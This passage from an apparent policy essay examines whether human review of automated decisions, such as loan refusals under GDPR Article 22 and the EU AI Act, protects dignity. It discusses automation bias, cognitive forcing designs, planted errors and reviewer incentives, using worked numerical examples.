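The complaint about the demeaning test is harder to accommodate, because it does not depend on the outcome. If the complaint is sound, a rule that covers only refusals does not address some offences against dignity. But a human interviewer who asked the same intrusive questions would presumably demean the person tested too, so the problem may be the test rather than the automation.

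The distinction between favourable and unfavourable decisions also fails when people compete for the same thing. If software gives a job to the candidate with the highest score, it rejects all the others in the same step, so the employer could hardly claim that the decision is favourable and needs no human review.

The GDPR dropped the directive's special treatment of successful requests, so a bank that relies on the contract exception must offer the safeguards whatever the result. A borrower who gets a smaller loan than she wanted can therefore ask for a human to review the decision if the shortfall affects her significantly.

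### Britain's general permission

Britain originally implemented the 1995 rule as a right to object, and later adopted Article 22 with the rest of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article. A controller may now make solely automated decisions on almost any lawful ground for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. For decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, the controller still needs explicit consent or must meet a test of substantial public interest.

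In return, the controller must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. These duties apply even if a statute authorises the decision, whereas EU law leaves the safeguards to the legislature that passes the statute. They also apply to decisions that a person approves without meaningful review, which the Act treats as solely automated.

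British law has thus adopted the view that safeguards are enough, and applies it more consistently than the GDPR does. Its new provisions on automated decisions do not mention dignity. The applicant has lost little if dignity requires only a fair chance to be heard by a person at some point. But if it requires someone to consider her case before the bank refuses her, she has lost the rule that might have obliged the bank to make sure someone did.

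### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own reform on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Under its version of Article 22, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality.

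The new wording changes little logically, since "allowed only if" means the same as "prohibited unless". It would even confirm that the bank must meet one of the conditions whether or not anyone objects. But it could still influence judges, who usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might interpret the conditions of a permission more generously.

The change to the contract exception is more important. Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, a controller must show that *automation* is necessary, which it is not if less intrusive means would also be effective. Their example of necessary automation is an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job. Under the Commission's text, the exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". A bank has to assess an applicant's credit before it lends, so it could probably use the exception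 even if its staff had time to make the assessment themselves.

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus proposal. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the opinion raised serious concerns. White highlights its opposition to a narrower definition of personal data. She also quotes the Supervisor calling for a high level of protection of "individual rights and freedoms", though the remarks she quotes do not mention dignity.

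The member states soon moved away from the Commission's wording. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that seemed to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, words the article as a right, as the May compromise text did. The CJEU has interpreted the existing right as a prohibition, and restoring the old wording would probably preserve that interpretation.

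But the June draft, like the May draft, keeps the Commission's approach to contracts. Under its recital on Article 22, controllers would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but they would not have to compare those solutions with a decision made by a person.

The table shows when a bank could let its software refuse a loan on the basis of ordinary financial data.

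| Rule | When may software refuse alone? | Can the applicant demand human intervention? | Does the provision mention dignity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the authorities interpret it | Automation is necessary for the contract, or there is consent or a law | Yes, unless a law sets other safeguards | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | On almost any lawful ground | Yes | No |
| Commission proposal of November 2025 | The decision is necessary for the contract, or there is consent or a law | Yes, unless a law sets other safeguards | No |
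| Council draft of June 2026 | As in the Commission proposal | Yes, unless a law sets other safeguards | No |

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, after four more months of negotiation, so the June wording is a guide to that position and not the final text. Automated decisions played little part in the public debate. White summarises what the states agreed on personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. In *AI*, the privacy organisation noyb mainly attacked a provision that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. Germany, whose constitution begins with human dignity, voted against the position with Austria and Estonia, but the German objections reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

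The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position, but noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs tabled to the proposal's data protection and online privacy rules.

The June draft gives "greater legal certainty" as the reason for changing Article 22. The change would make the rules clearer for banks, which could routinely use software to refuse applicants. A clerk would review a case only if the applicant asked, and would already have the software's refusal in front of him.

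## Can human review be arranged so that the reviewer judges independently?

A clerk who reviews a refusal usually knows what the software decided before he opens the file, so he starts with a reason to agree. To counter this, the EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them.

### What the AI Act requires

The relevant duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including AI for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Under the Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it, and its deployer is whoever uses it professionally. A bank that buys scoring software is therefore a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

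*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any given case. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

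A bank could arguably meet these requirements without anyone looking at each application, if an employee monitors the software and can stop it. Version A of the loan example, where the software refuses the applicant on its own, might therefore comply with Article 14. The bank would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to check every result. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9%. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the ground that two checks would be disproportionate.

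Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, a decision about them. The applicant in version C would therefore learn about the score even though a clerk examined her file. But Article 26 sets no limit on caseloads, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, organisations often assume that an organisational chart proves adequate oversight.

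The European Commission's *Article 86* adds a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect a person and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be *solely* automated, so the clerk's signature does not remove this right. In version B, where he signs without opening the file, an honest bank would have to tell the applicant that the score determined the decision.

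Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to have anyone reconsider the refusal, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. That is a fair assessment for version A, but in version C Article 86 may be her only right to an explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the applicant would most need to know what the clerk considered besides the score.

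### When do these duties begin?

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The two articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are regulated products or their safety components, such as medical devices.

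The Act exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps the same scoring software could avoid these duties indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not expressly postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

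The same regulation also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

### Who must make the reviewer aware of his bias?

The AI Act names automation bias but does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias. They suggest that the omission of algorithm aversion may reflect a preference for human autonomy, under which wrongly rejecting a machine's output is less serious than wrongly accepting it. They warn that providers might then design systems that encourage reviewers to reject too much, to the disadvantage of deployers and the people concerned.

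Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty to raise awareness of automation bias does not match the causes of the bias. Article 14 places this duty on the provider, who controls the system's design and instructions. But workload, training, accountability and the social environment also affect how much reviewers defer to the system, and the deployer controls most of these. They therefore argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to raise awareness too, because reviewers can hardly have the necessary "training" and "support" without it. This reading is reasonable, though Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

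Providers could also limit reviewers' workload. Article 14 lets them identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so a provider could specify that a clerk should review no more than 12 files a day. But it has little commercial reason to do so, since banks buy scoring software largely to save time.

Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might argue that it only had to enable awareness and did so with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this defence because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

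That inference is weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their computer made mistakes but still followed most of its false instructions. A bank could prove that its clerk had passed a course on automation bias, and he might still sign every refusal without reading it.

It is also hard to prove that the bias occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision is rarely enough evidence, and that re-creating the reviewer's situation in an experiment would be slow and expensive. They consider expert testimony the most practical evidence. For example, a psychologist could examine what the reviewers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions.

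Even an expert may not know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats its hiring software as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75%. A reviewer who accepts this result may have deferred to the software, or she may have reasonably judged that a difference of one person is too small to show unfairness.

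Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the AI Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. Such standards would be easier to enforce than a requirement of awareness, since an inspector can check, for example, whether a bank limits caseloads. They add that a decision that complies with the Act can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because under the SCHUFA judgment the score may have been decisive.

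### One thousand refusals

Suppose the bank's software proposes to refuse 1,000 applicants, and 100 of these refusals are wrong because the applicants would have repaid. One reviewer assesses every file independently and corrects 70 of the 100 errors. Another assesses a random tenth of the files equally well and signs the rest unread. He sees about ten of the wrong refusals and corrects about seven. Both have signed 1,000 files, so a bank that counts signatures would report the same amount of human review for each.

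Reviewers can also overturn correct refusals. The table shows the expected results if they overturn 5% or 10% of the correct refusals they assess.

| | Assesses all 1,000 files | Assesses 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 70 | 7 |
| Wrong refusals remaining | 30 | 93 |
| Correct refusals overturned, at 5% | 45 | 4.5 |
| Total errors, at 5% | 75 | 97.5 |
| Correct refusals overturned, at 10% | 90 | 9 |
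| Total errors, at 10% | 120 | 102 |

Without review there would be 100 errors. The thorough reviewer therefore improves on the software only if he overturns fewer than about 7.8% of the correct refusals (70 out of 900). Above that rate, more thorough review leads to more errors.

This treats a wrong refusal and a bad loan as equally serious, which the applicant and the bank may both dispute. If a wrong refusal counts twice as much, the thorough reviewer does more good than harm even at 10%. He has also independently assessed all 1,000 people, while the other reviewer has done so for only 100. On most accounts of dignity discussed earlier, that matters even to people who were correctly refused.

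### Before the decision or after it?

A prior review can reach everyone, including people who would never complain. But at 40 minutes per file, assessing 1,000 files takes about 667 hours, or 83 working days. The reviewer also has only what the bank has already collected, which may not include a letter about the applicant's stay in hospital.

In a later review, the reviewer sees only the files of applicants who object. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 object, and ten of them were wrongly refused. A reviewer who spots 70% of the errors corrects seven, as many as the reviewer who assessed 100 random files, with less than a third of the work. This reviewer may correct more, because people who object can send new information. But 93 wrong refusals remain, and 90 of them affect people who never objected.

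A later reviewer has a further reason to defer, because the bank has already sent the refusal and overturning it means admitting a mistake. This is worse if the same clerk handles the objection. The bank could combine the advantages of both kinds of review by telling applicants that it intends to refuse them and inviting them to respond before it decides. Everyone facing refusal would get the chance to explain, and the reviewer would have something to read besides the score. This would delay decisions, and applicants who don't respond would still be judged on what is already in their files.

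### A duty of the organisation

In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, a Brussels Privacy Hub working paper, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue that human intervention is a procedural duty that helps organisations comply with the law and show that they have done so, and that lawyers should stop seeing it mainly as an individual right. They base this on the GDPR's accountability principle, which makes controllers responsible for proving compliance.

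The individual right to human intervention has a practical weakness because an applicant can demand that a person review her case, but she cannot see how the reviewer does it or compare her case with other people's.

The bank can see all of them. Under a procedural duty, it would have to plan the review in its data protection impact assessment, measure whether reviewers change anything, and keep checking. Running a review that could not work would be a breach, even if no applicant had complained. There is some precedent for enforcing safeguards this way. Lazcoz and de Hert mention that Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly for not taking the measures that Article 22(3) requires.

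One objection is that organisations would produce paperwork instead of independent judgment. The bank writes its own impact assessment, which can describe an excellent procedure that nobody follows. The duty is useful only if a regulator asks for results, such as how many known errors the reviewers caught.

Another objection is that placing the duty on the organisation leaves out the person who is owed the assessment. If dignity gives a loan applicant a claim to a hearing, it isn't enough for the bank to satisfy a regulator. But the bank's duty is compatible with a right for the applicant to object, and both are needed. The applicant can supply facts that the bank does not have, and the bank must give someone the time and authority to consider them.

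### Why not just explain the score?

Article 14 relies partly on reviewers being able to interpret a system's output, but explanations don't reliably make people more critical. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased acceptance even of incorrect recommendations. It also cites *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports five studies with 731 people. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

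An explanation that reads "missed payments: strong negative effect" would not help the clerk find out why the applicant missed them. He would have to ask her, which takes longer than signing. Several other measures change what the reviewer does instead of what the software shows him. Psychologists call some of these cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

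### Judging before seeing the output

The reviewer can record his own decision first, then see the machine's and decide whether to change his mind. A randomised experiment from 2026, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with trainee teachers. One group judged each scenario before seeing an AI recommendation and another saw the recommendation first. Some recommendations matched the experts' answers and others were misleading. Judging first made the trainees less susceptible to the misleading recommendations.

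*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, and compared them with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. In one design people answered before seeing the advice, in another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. The three designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the explanations. On average, they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

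The least encouraging result comes from a study cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The task is closer to the loan clerk's because both involve predicting someone's conduct. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggests that automation bias may be stronger in predictive tasks because they are harder. In the experiment with tumour samples, experts who had already recorded an estimate still abandoned some correct judgments after seeing the AI's estimate.

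Judging first also helps to detect automation bias, even if it does not change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), in the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch series on technology, recommends it for this reason when tasks are not urgent. The bank would know what the clerk thought before he saw the score. If he decided to grant 100 loans and then refused 90 of them after seeing low scores, the bank should ask him why.

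The main drawback is that the clerk must assess every file in full, so the software saves him no time. The method also fails if he can guess the output. If he receives only proposed refusals, say 1,000 of them, he knows the output for each one. To conceal it, the bank would have to mix in applications that the software would approve, and adding 1,000 of those would double his work.

### Hiding or delaying the score

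The bank could also withhold the score and give the clerk only the information behind it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) says that people then have to consider the options themselves, although the information may help them focus. The paper objects that such information still explains only the machine's decision. It proposes helping people examine their own hypotheses instead. The clerk, for example, might see evidence for and against the idea that the missed payments were a temporary problem.

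Hiding only part of the output may not help much. *AI Watchdog* reports that showing partial AI solutions reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with giving no explanation, but less than showing complete solutions did. Delay also has a drawback. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports that the forcing designs Buçinca and colleagues tested reduced reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice.

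Permanently hiding an accurate score wastes information. In the earlier example, a clerk deciding alone made 150 errors in 1,000 applications and the system made 100. The bank could instead let the two decide separately and send disagreements to a second clerk. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 220 cases and are both wrong in 15. A second clerk who decides 85% of the disputed cases correctly makes 33 errors, which brings the total to 48.

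That is less than half the system's own errors, but the estimate is optimistic because disputed cases are probably harder than average and the same data may mislead both the clerks and the system. The bank also has to pay for 1,220 full assessments.

### Requiring written reasons

Having to write down reasons makes it harder for a reviewer to sign without thinking, if the bank requires reasons for accepting the score as well as for overriding it. Polish counsellors had to give reasons only when they changed the computer's result, and they hardly ever changed it.

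The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct erroneous suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra effort. The experiment did not test a requirement to give written reasons, but it suggests that reviewers would defer to the system more if they had to fill in a form only when overriding it.

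Requiring the same paperwork for accepting a score as for rejecting it removes the disadvantage of rejecting it, but doesn't ensure that the reviewer thinks independently. A clerk can write "insufficient creditworthiness" 60 times a day, and a language model can produce reasons that are more varied but just as empty. A better form would ask for something that can't be taken from the score. Some medical checklists require doctors to consider an alternative diagnosis before they accept the first. Similarly, the form could require the clerk to name one innocent explanation for an applicant's missed payments and say how he ruled it out.

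At five minutes per file, completing 1,000 such forms takes about 83 hours. But the applicant may benefit, because a specific reason gives her something to answer.

### Planting known errors

The bank can insert files in which it knows the software's verdict is wrong and see whether the reviewer notices. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

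The best argument for planting errors is that the clerk otherwise gets almost no feedback on mistaken refusals. Jones and colleagues found that feedback on a language model's errors made students much more sceptical of it. TechDispatch also cites research in which exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. Both findings suggest that people need to experience a machine's mistakes and not just hear about them, though neither shows that occasional planted errors keep people alert for years.

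Planted errors also measure the reviewer's performance, which agreement rates cannot do. If he catches 35 of 50, his detection rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. If he catches only two, the bank has strong evidence that he isn't assessing the files. A regulator could ask for the detection rate without knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

Realistic errors are hard to make, however. The bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so it would have to take the file of a former borrower who repaid and attach a false low score. Such files may differ from those of people it usually refuses, and clerks may learn to recognise them. Too many planted errors could also make clerks so suspicious that they overturn more correct refusals. Reviewing 50 planted files at 40 minutes each takes about 33 hours. The bank should count the results for these files separately from those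 for real applicants.

### Protecting people who override

Reviewers are unlikely to override a system if doing so gets them into trouble. TechDispatch says that they must not fear explicit or implicit consequences for an override. Performance targets can also discourage overrides, and TechDispatch gives the example of Robodebt. From 2016 to 2019, this Australian scheme used automated matching of income data to claim money back from welfare recipients. Staff could in theory override the results, but management set targets for the number of debt notices, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

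Besides fear and targets, concern for the employer's interests can keep a reviewer from judging independently. TechDispatch describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system, either one designed to reduce bias or one that was not, and others received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan clerk who thinks the bank wants fewer risky borrowers might therefore follow a doubtful refusal even if nobody would punish him for overriding it.

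Protecting the reviewer from blame also gives him no reason to open the file. If he is equally safe accepting or overriding a score, accepting it is still quickest. The bank would have to reward careful assessment as well, for example by giving him credit in his performance review for catching planted errors.

Letting clerks override the score will lead to some bad loans, and perhaps some favouritism. The bank can limit both without questioning each override. It could compare repayment on all the loans clerks granted against the score with repayment on loans just above the cut-off, and check whether clerks override more often for some groups than for others. A clerk would then answer for a pattern of poor judgment, but not for a single borrower who defaulted after losing her job.

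### Setting a minimum time

A minimum review time stops managers from setting targets that make assessment impossible. TechDispatch recommends giving reviewers enough time but points out that the amount depends on the task. Judging whether a photograph shows a driving offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving.

Experiments have tested short delays and time pressure more than minimum times for casework. One of the forcing designs tested by Buçinca and colleagues was a compulsory wait. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, as *Stuck on Suggestions* notes. A clerk who must keep a file open for 15 minutes can spend most of that time on something else, and clerks who do use the time may resent the delay in easy cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that stricter forcing improved decisions but made systems less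 pleasant to use, and that too much disruption can reduce performance.

Fifteen minutes for each of 1,000 files adds up to 250 hours. A limit on daily caseloads would take about as much time and be more flexible, because the clerk could spend two minutes on an obvious case and an hour on a difficult one. An inspector could also enforce it easily by counting the files a clerk signed each day. Even if the clerk signed only 12, the inspector would need other evidence, such as the clerk's record on planted errors, to know whether he spent the time reviewing them.

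## Does a human decision protect dignity better than a machine's?

People's tendency to defer to machines is a reason to limit automated decisions, but it is also a reason to doubt human review, the usual remedy, because reviewers may defer to the machine too. The argument from dignity therefore holds only if deference is common enough to harm people and reviewers still judge independently often enough for their review to help.

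Suppose a regulator objects that the bank's software refuses loan applicants on its own, as in version A of the loan example. The bank responds by having a clerk sign every refusal, and he signs without opening the files, as in version B. The woman who missed payments while she was in hospital is still refused without anyone considering her explanation. She may even be worse off, because the signed letter suggests that a person decided, which gives her less reason to ask for a person to review it. If a court accepts the signature as proof that a person decided, she also loses the safeguards of Article 22. If a refusal causes a scandal, the bank can blame the clerk, although his managers chose the software and set his targets.

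Jones's earlier paper, *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), describes this pattern in five legal responses to automation, on subjects ranging from railway safety to automated phone calls. Lawmakers who wanted to protect some value simply put a human into the process or took one out, and the value ended up less secure. Jones also gives an example of people and machines working well together, a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with computers beat both a supercomputer and teams that included grandmasters, because they had a better way of working with their machines.

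Reviewers are less likely to defer to the machine when they have enough time, fresh information and no reason to fear disagreeing. A regulator could resolve the dilemma by requiring those conditions, which would lead to version C, where the clerk examines the file. Critics of the right to a human decision doubt that lawmakers will do this, and some also doubt that the applicant would gain much if they did.

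### A human face on a machine's decision

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask whether a person really influences a decision and, separately, whether a person appears to. Combining the answers gives four cases, which the table applies to the loan.

| | A person really decides | The software really decides |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant thinks a person decided | Version C | Version B |
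| The applicant thinks software decided | An "instant" online decision that staff secretly make | Version A, if the bank is open about it |

They call the case in version B "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older technology without performing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns someone away for having a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. Because the clerk is a person, it seems that a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. The bank clerk in version B has that authority but doesn't use it, so the applicant is no better off.

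Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that such a mismatch can alienate people, injure their dignity and deprive them of a real chance to contest the decision. It also harms the public, because citizens cannot debate whether to accept automated lending if every refusal seems to come from a person.

The deception is a separate wrong from the missing assessment, and it is much easier to correct. The bank could write that its software refused the loan and that nobody examined the file. The applicant would still have no assessment, but she would know what to complain about. An honest version A therefore treats her better in this respect than version B, even on accounts of dignity under which the two are otherwise equivalent.

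People can also value human contact for its own sake. In 2019 a doctor used a video screen mounted on a robot to tell a patient that he was dying, which upset the patient's American family. They were objecting to how the news was delivered, since a human was speaking. Tact is part of what people want from a human decision-maker, and a clerk who didn't make the decision can offer it. A sympathetic phone call from the bank is decent as long as the caller doesn't pretend that she can change the result.

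### Adding a human without a job to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, take no position on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree among themselves. They criticize lawmakers for adding people to automated systems without saying what these people are for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have drawn up since 1951. Adding a clerk to a bank's software may not combine the software's consistency with the clerk's flexibility, although the lists make that seem possible. The clerk's prejudices may make decisions less consistent, and the software may work too fast for him to be flexible.

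Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human might have in an automated decision. He might correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, justify decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or bear responsibility. He might also be there to show that the authorities have done something, to slow the system down, to keep his job, or to help people use the system. One person can have several of these roles, but they may conflict. A clerk whose job is to correct errors should sign the obvious cases quickly and spend his day on the doubtful ones. If his job is to give everyone a respectful hearing, he cannot rush the obvious cases. If a law requires only "human intervention", a bank does not know which role to train him for, and a regulator cannot tell whether he is succeeding.

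Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument that a human protects dignity. In the strong form, the mere presence of a human makes a decision more humane. In the weak form, which they find more palatable, the human has to do something that makes the decision less objectifying, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting her contest the result. Version B is a good reason to reject the strong form, because the applicant gains nothing from the clerk's presence. But the weak form leaves open whether something other than a human could make the decision less objectifying in the same way.

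The role of bearing responsibility is the easiest to abuse. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit another ship and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had let steering control pass from one station to another without the helmsmen noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers. The bank clerk could likewise have to answer for hundreds of refusals by software he neither chose nor understood.

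Adding a human reviewer may reduce errors but still leave many. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the review did not necessarily cause the whole difference. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

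Ben Green, whose 2022 article Crootof and colleagues draw on, would probably see this settlement as part of the problem. He examined more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. He argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that it is somewhat circular to ask people to supervise systems designed to outperform them. More seriously, he argued that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their flaws. An authority criticised for using such an algorithm can point to the human reviewer and keep using it.

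This charge is strongest when the fault is in the system rather than in a particular case. If the credit score unfairly penalises people from one district, a clerk who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice, however careful he is, but his presence may reassure a regulator who would otherwise have examined the score. Green therefore proposed moving from human to institutional oversight. That would help the people of the district, but the woman who was in hospital would still have no one to talk to, and a score that is sound in general may miss what happened to her. An authority's ability to use a safeguard as an excuse is a reason to demand evidence that the safeguard works, but not necessarily a reason to abolish it.

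### A right to a better machine?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 article about public authorities in the United States, Huq finds no general justification for such a right. He considers four possible grounds: accuracy, the interests of the person judged, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

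Huq first disputes that humans treat people with more dignity than machines do. Someone who applies for welfare in person must expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may rank her in a minute or take a dislike to her. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who already suffer from stigma, might find an impersonal system easier to bear because it doesn't look down on them. He also notes that people confide in an automated therapist because they do not feel judged.

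This is a good objection to assuming that a human decision is always more respectful, but Huq compares a hurried or hostile official with a machine that works well. The clerk in version C is neither, and a badly designed system can also humiliate people, as Michigan's surely did with its false accusations. The applicant may prefer that no stranger reads about her illness, so she has a reason to want a choice between the clerk and the machine. She might still lose something if the bank offered her only the machine.

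Huq's second argument concerns errors. He begins with a case reported by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, failed an automated background check when she applied for housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but thinks it is a misleading guide to policy, because human reviewers also overturn correct results. Several studies have found that probation officers made risk predictions less accurate when they overrode a statistical tool.

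American federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found larger racial disparities. Judges may have been responding to circumstances that the guidelines ignored, so greater differences do not by themselves show worse sentencing, but racial disparities between otherwise similar defendants are much harder to defend.

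Huq anticipates the reply that only people with bad outcomes should get a review. He answers that those who appeal will often be the wealthier or better informed rather than those with the best cases. The strength of his answer depends on who appeals. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, 30 are appealed, and the reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong refusals she sees.

- If ten of the 30 have good cases, she corrects seven errors. She does net harm only if she also grants more than seven of the other 20 loans, or 35%.
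- If the 30 are simply the most persistent applicants, only about three have good cases. She corrects about two, and does net harm once she grants more than about 8% of the others.

Huq is right that appeals can increase errors, but they need not. The bank can reduce that risk by making it easy to appeal and asking for facts the software did not have.

Huq would prefer to help people like Taylor by improving the system's data, so that it stops making that kind of mistake. He fears that correcting cases one at a time may delay this improvement. Individual corrections may also speed it up, because the authority can learn from each successful appeal where the data are wrong. Improving the data later would not have housed Taylor at the time.

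The right to a well-calibrated machine may not help a loan applicant who is refused but would have repaid. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do, for a tool that does not rely on flawed data and meets the usual standards of the industry, and he leaves the details for later work. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that 20 out of 100 people with an estimated 20% risk of default do default. If the bank refuses all 100, it turns away 80 who would have repaid, but the score is still perfectly calibrated, so this part of the test gives none of the 100 grounds for complaint.

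Huq accepts this kind of result. He argues that an error alone is neither a legal nor a moral wrong, because even criminal courts tolerate some mistaken convictions. But courts tolerate them only after a trial in which the defendant could answer the charge. The 80 applicants had no similar chance, so the comparison with criminal courts supports Huq's view of errors better than it supports refusing people without a hearing.

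He also wrote that there was not yet strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. Experiments with radiologists and language models have since provided that evidence. On balance it supports his argument, because the more readily reviewers defer to the machine, the less a right to human review achieves and the more the decision depends on the machine.

### What do the people judged want?

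Huq suspects that the demand for a human reviewer may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which may fade as people get used to machines. Surveys and experiments can show how strong the preference is now and what it is about, but not whether it will fade.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Each participant made eight choices. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered. They could then estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a participant chose a system.

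| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| A person decides after an AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
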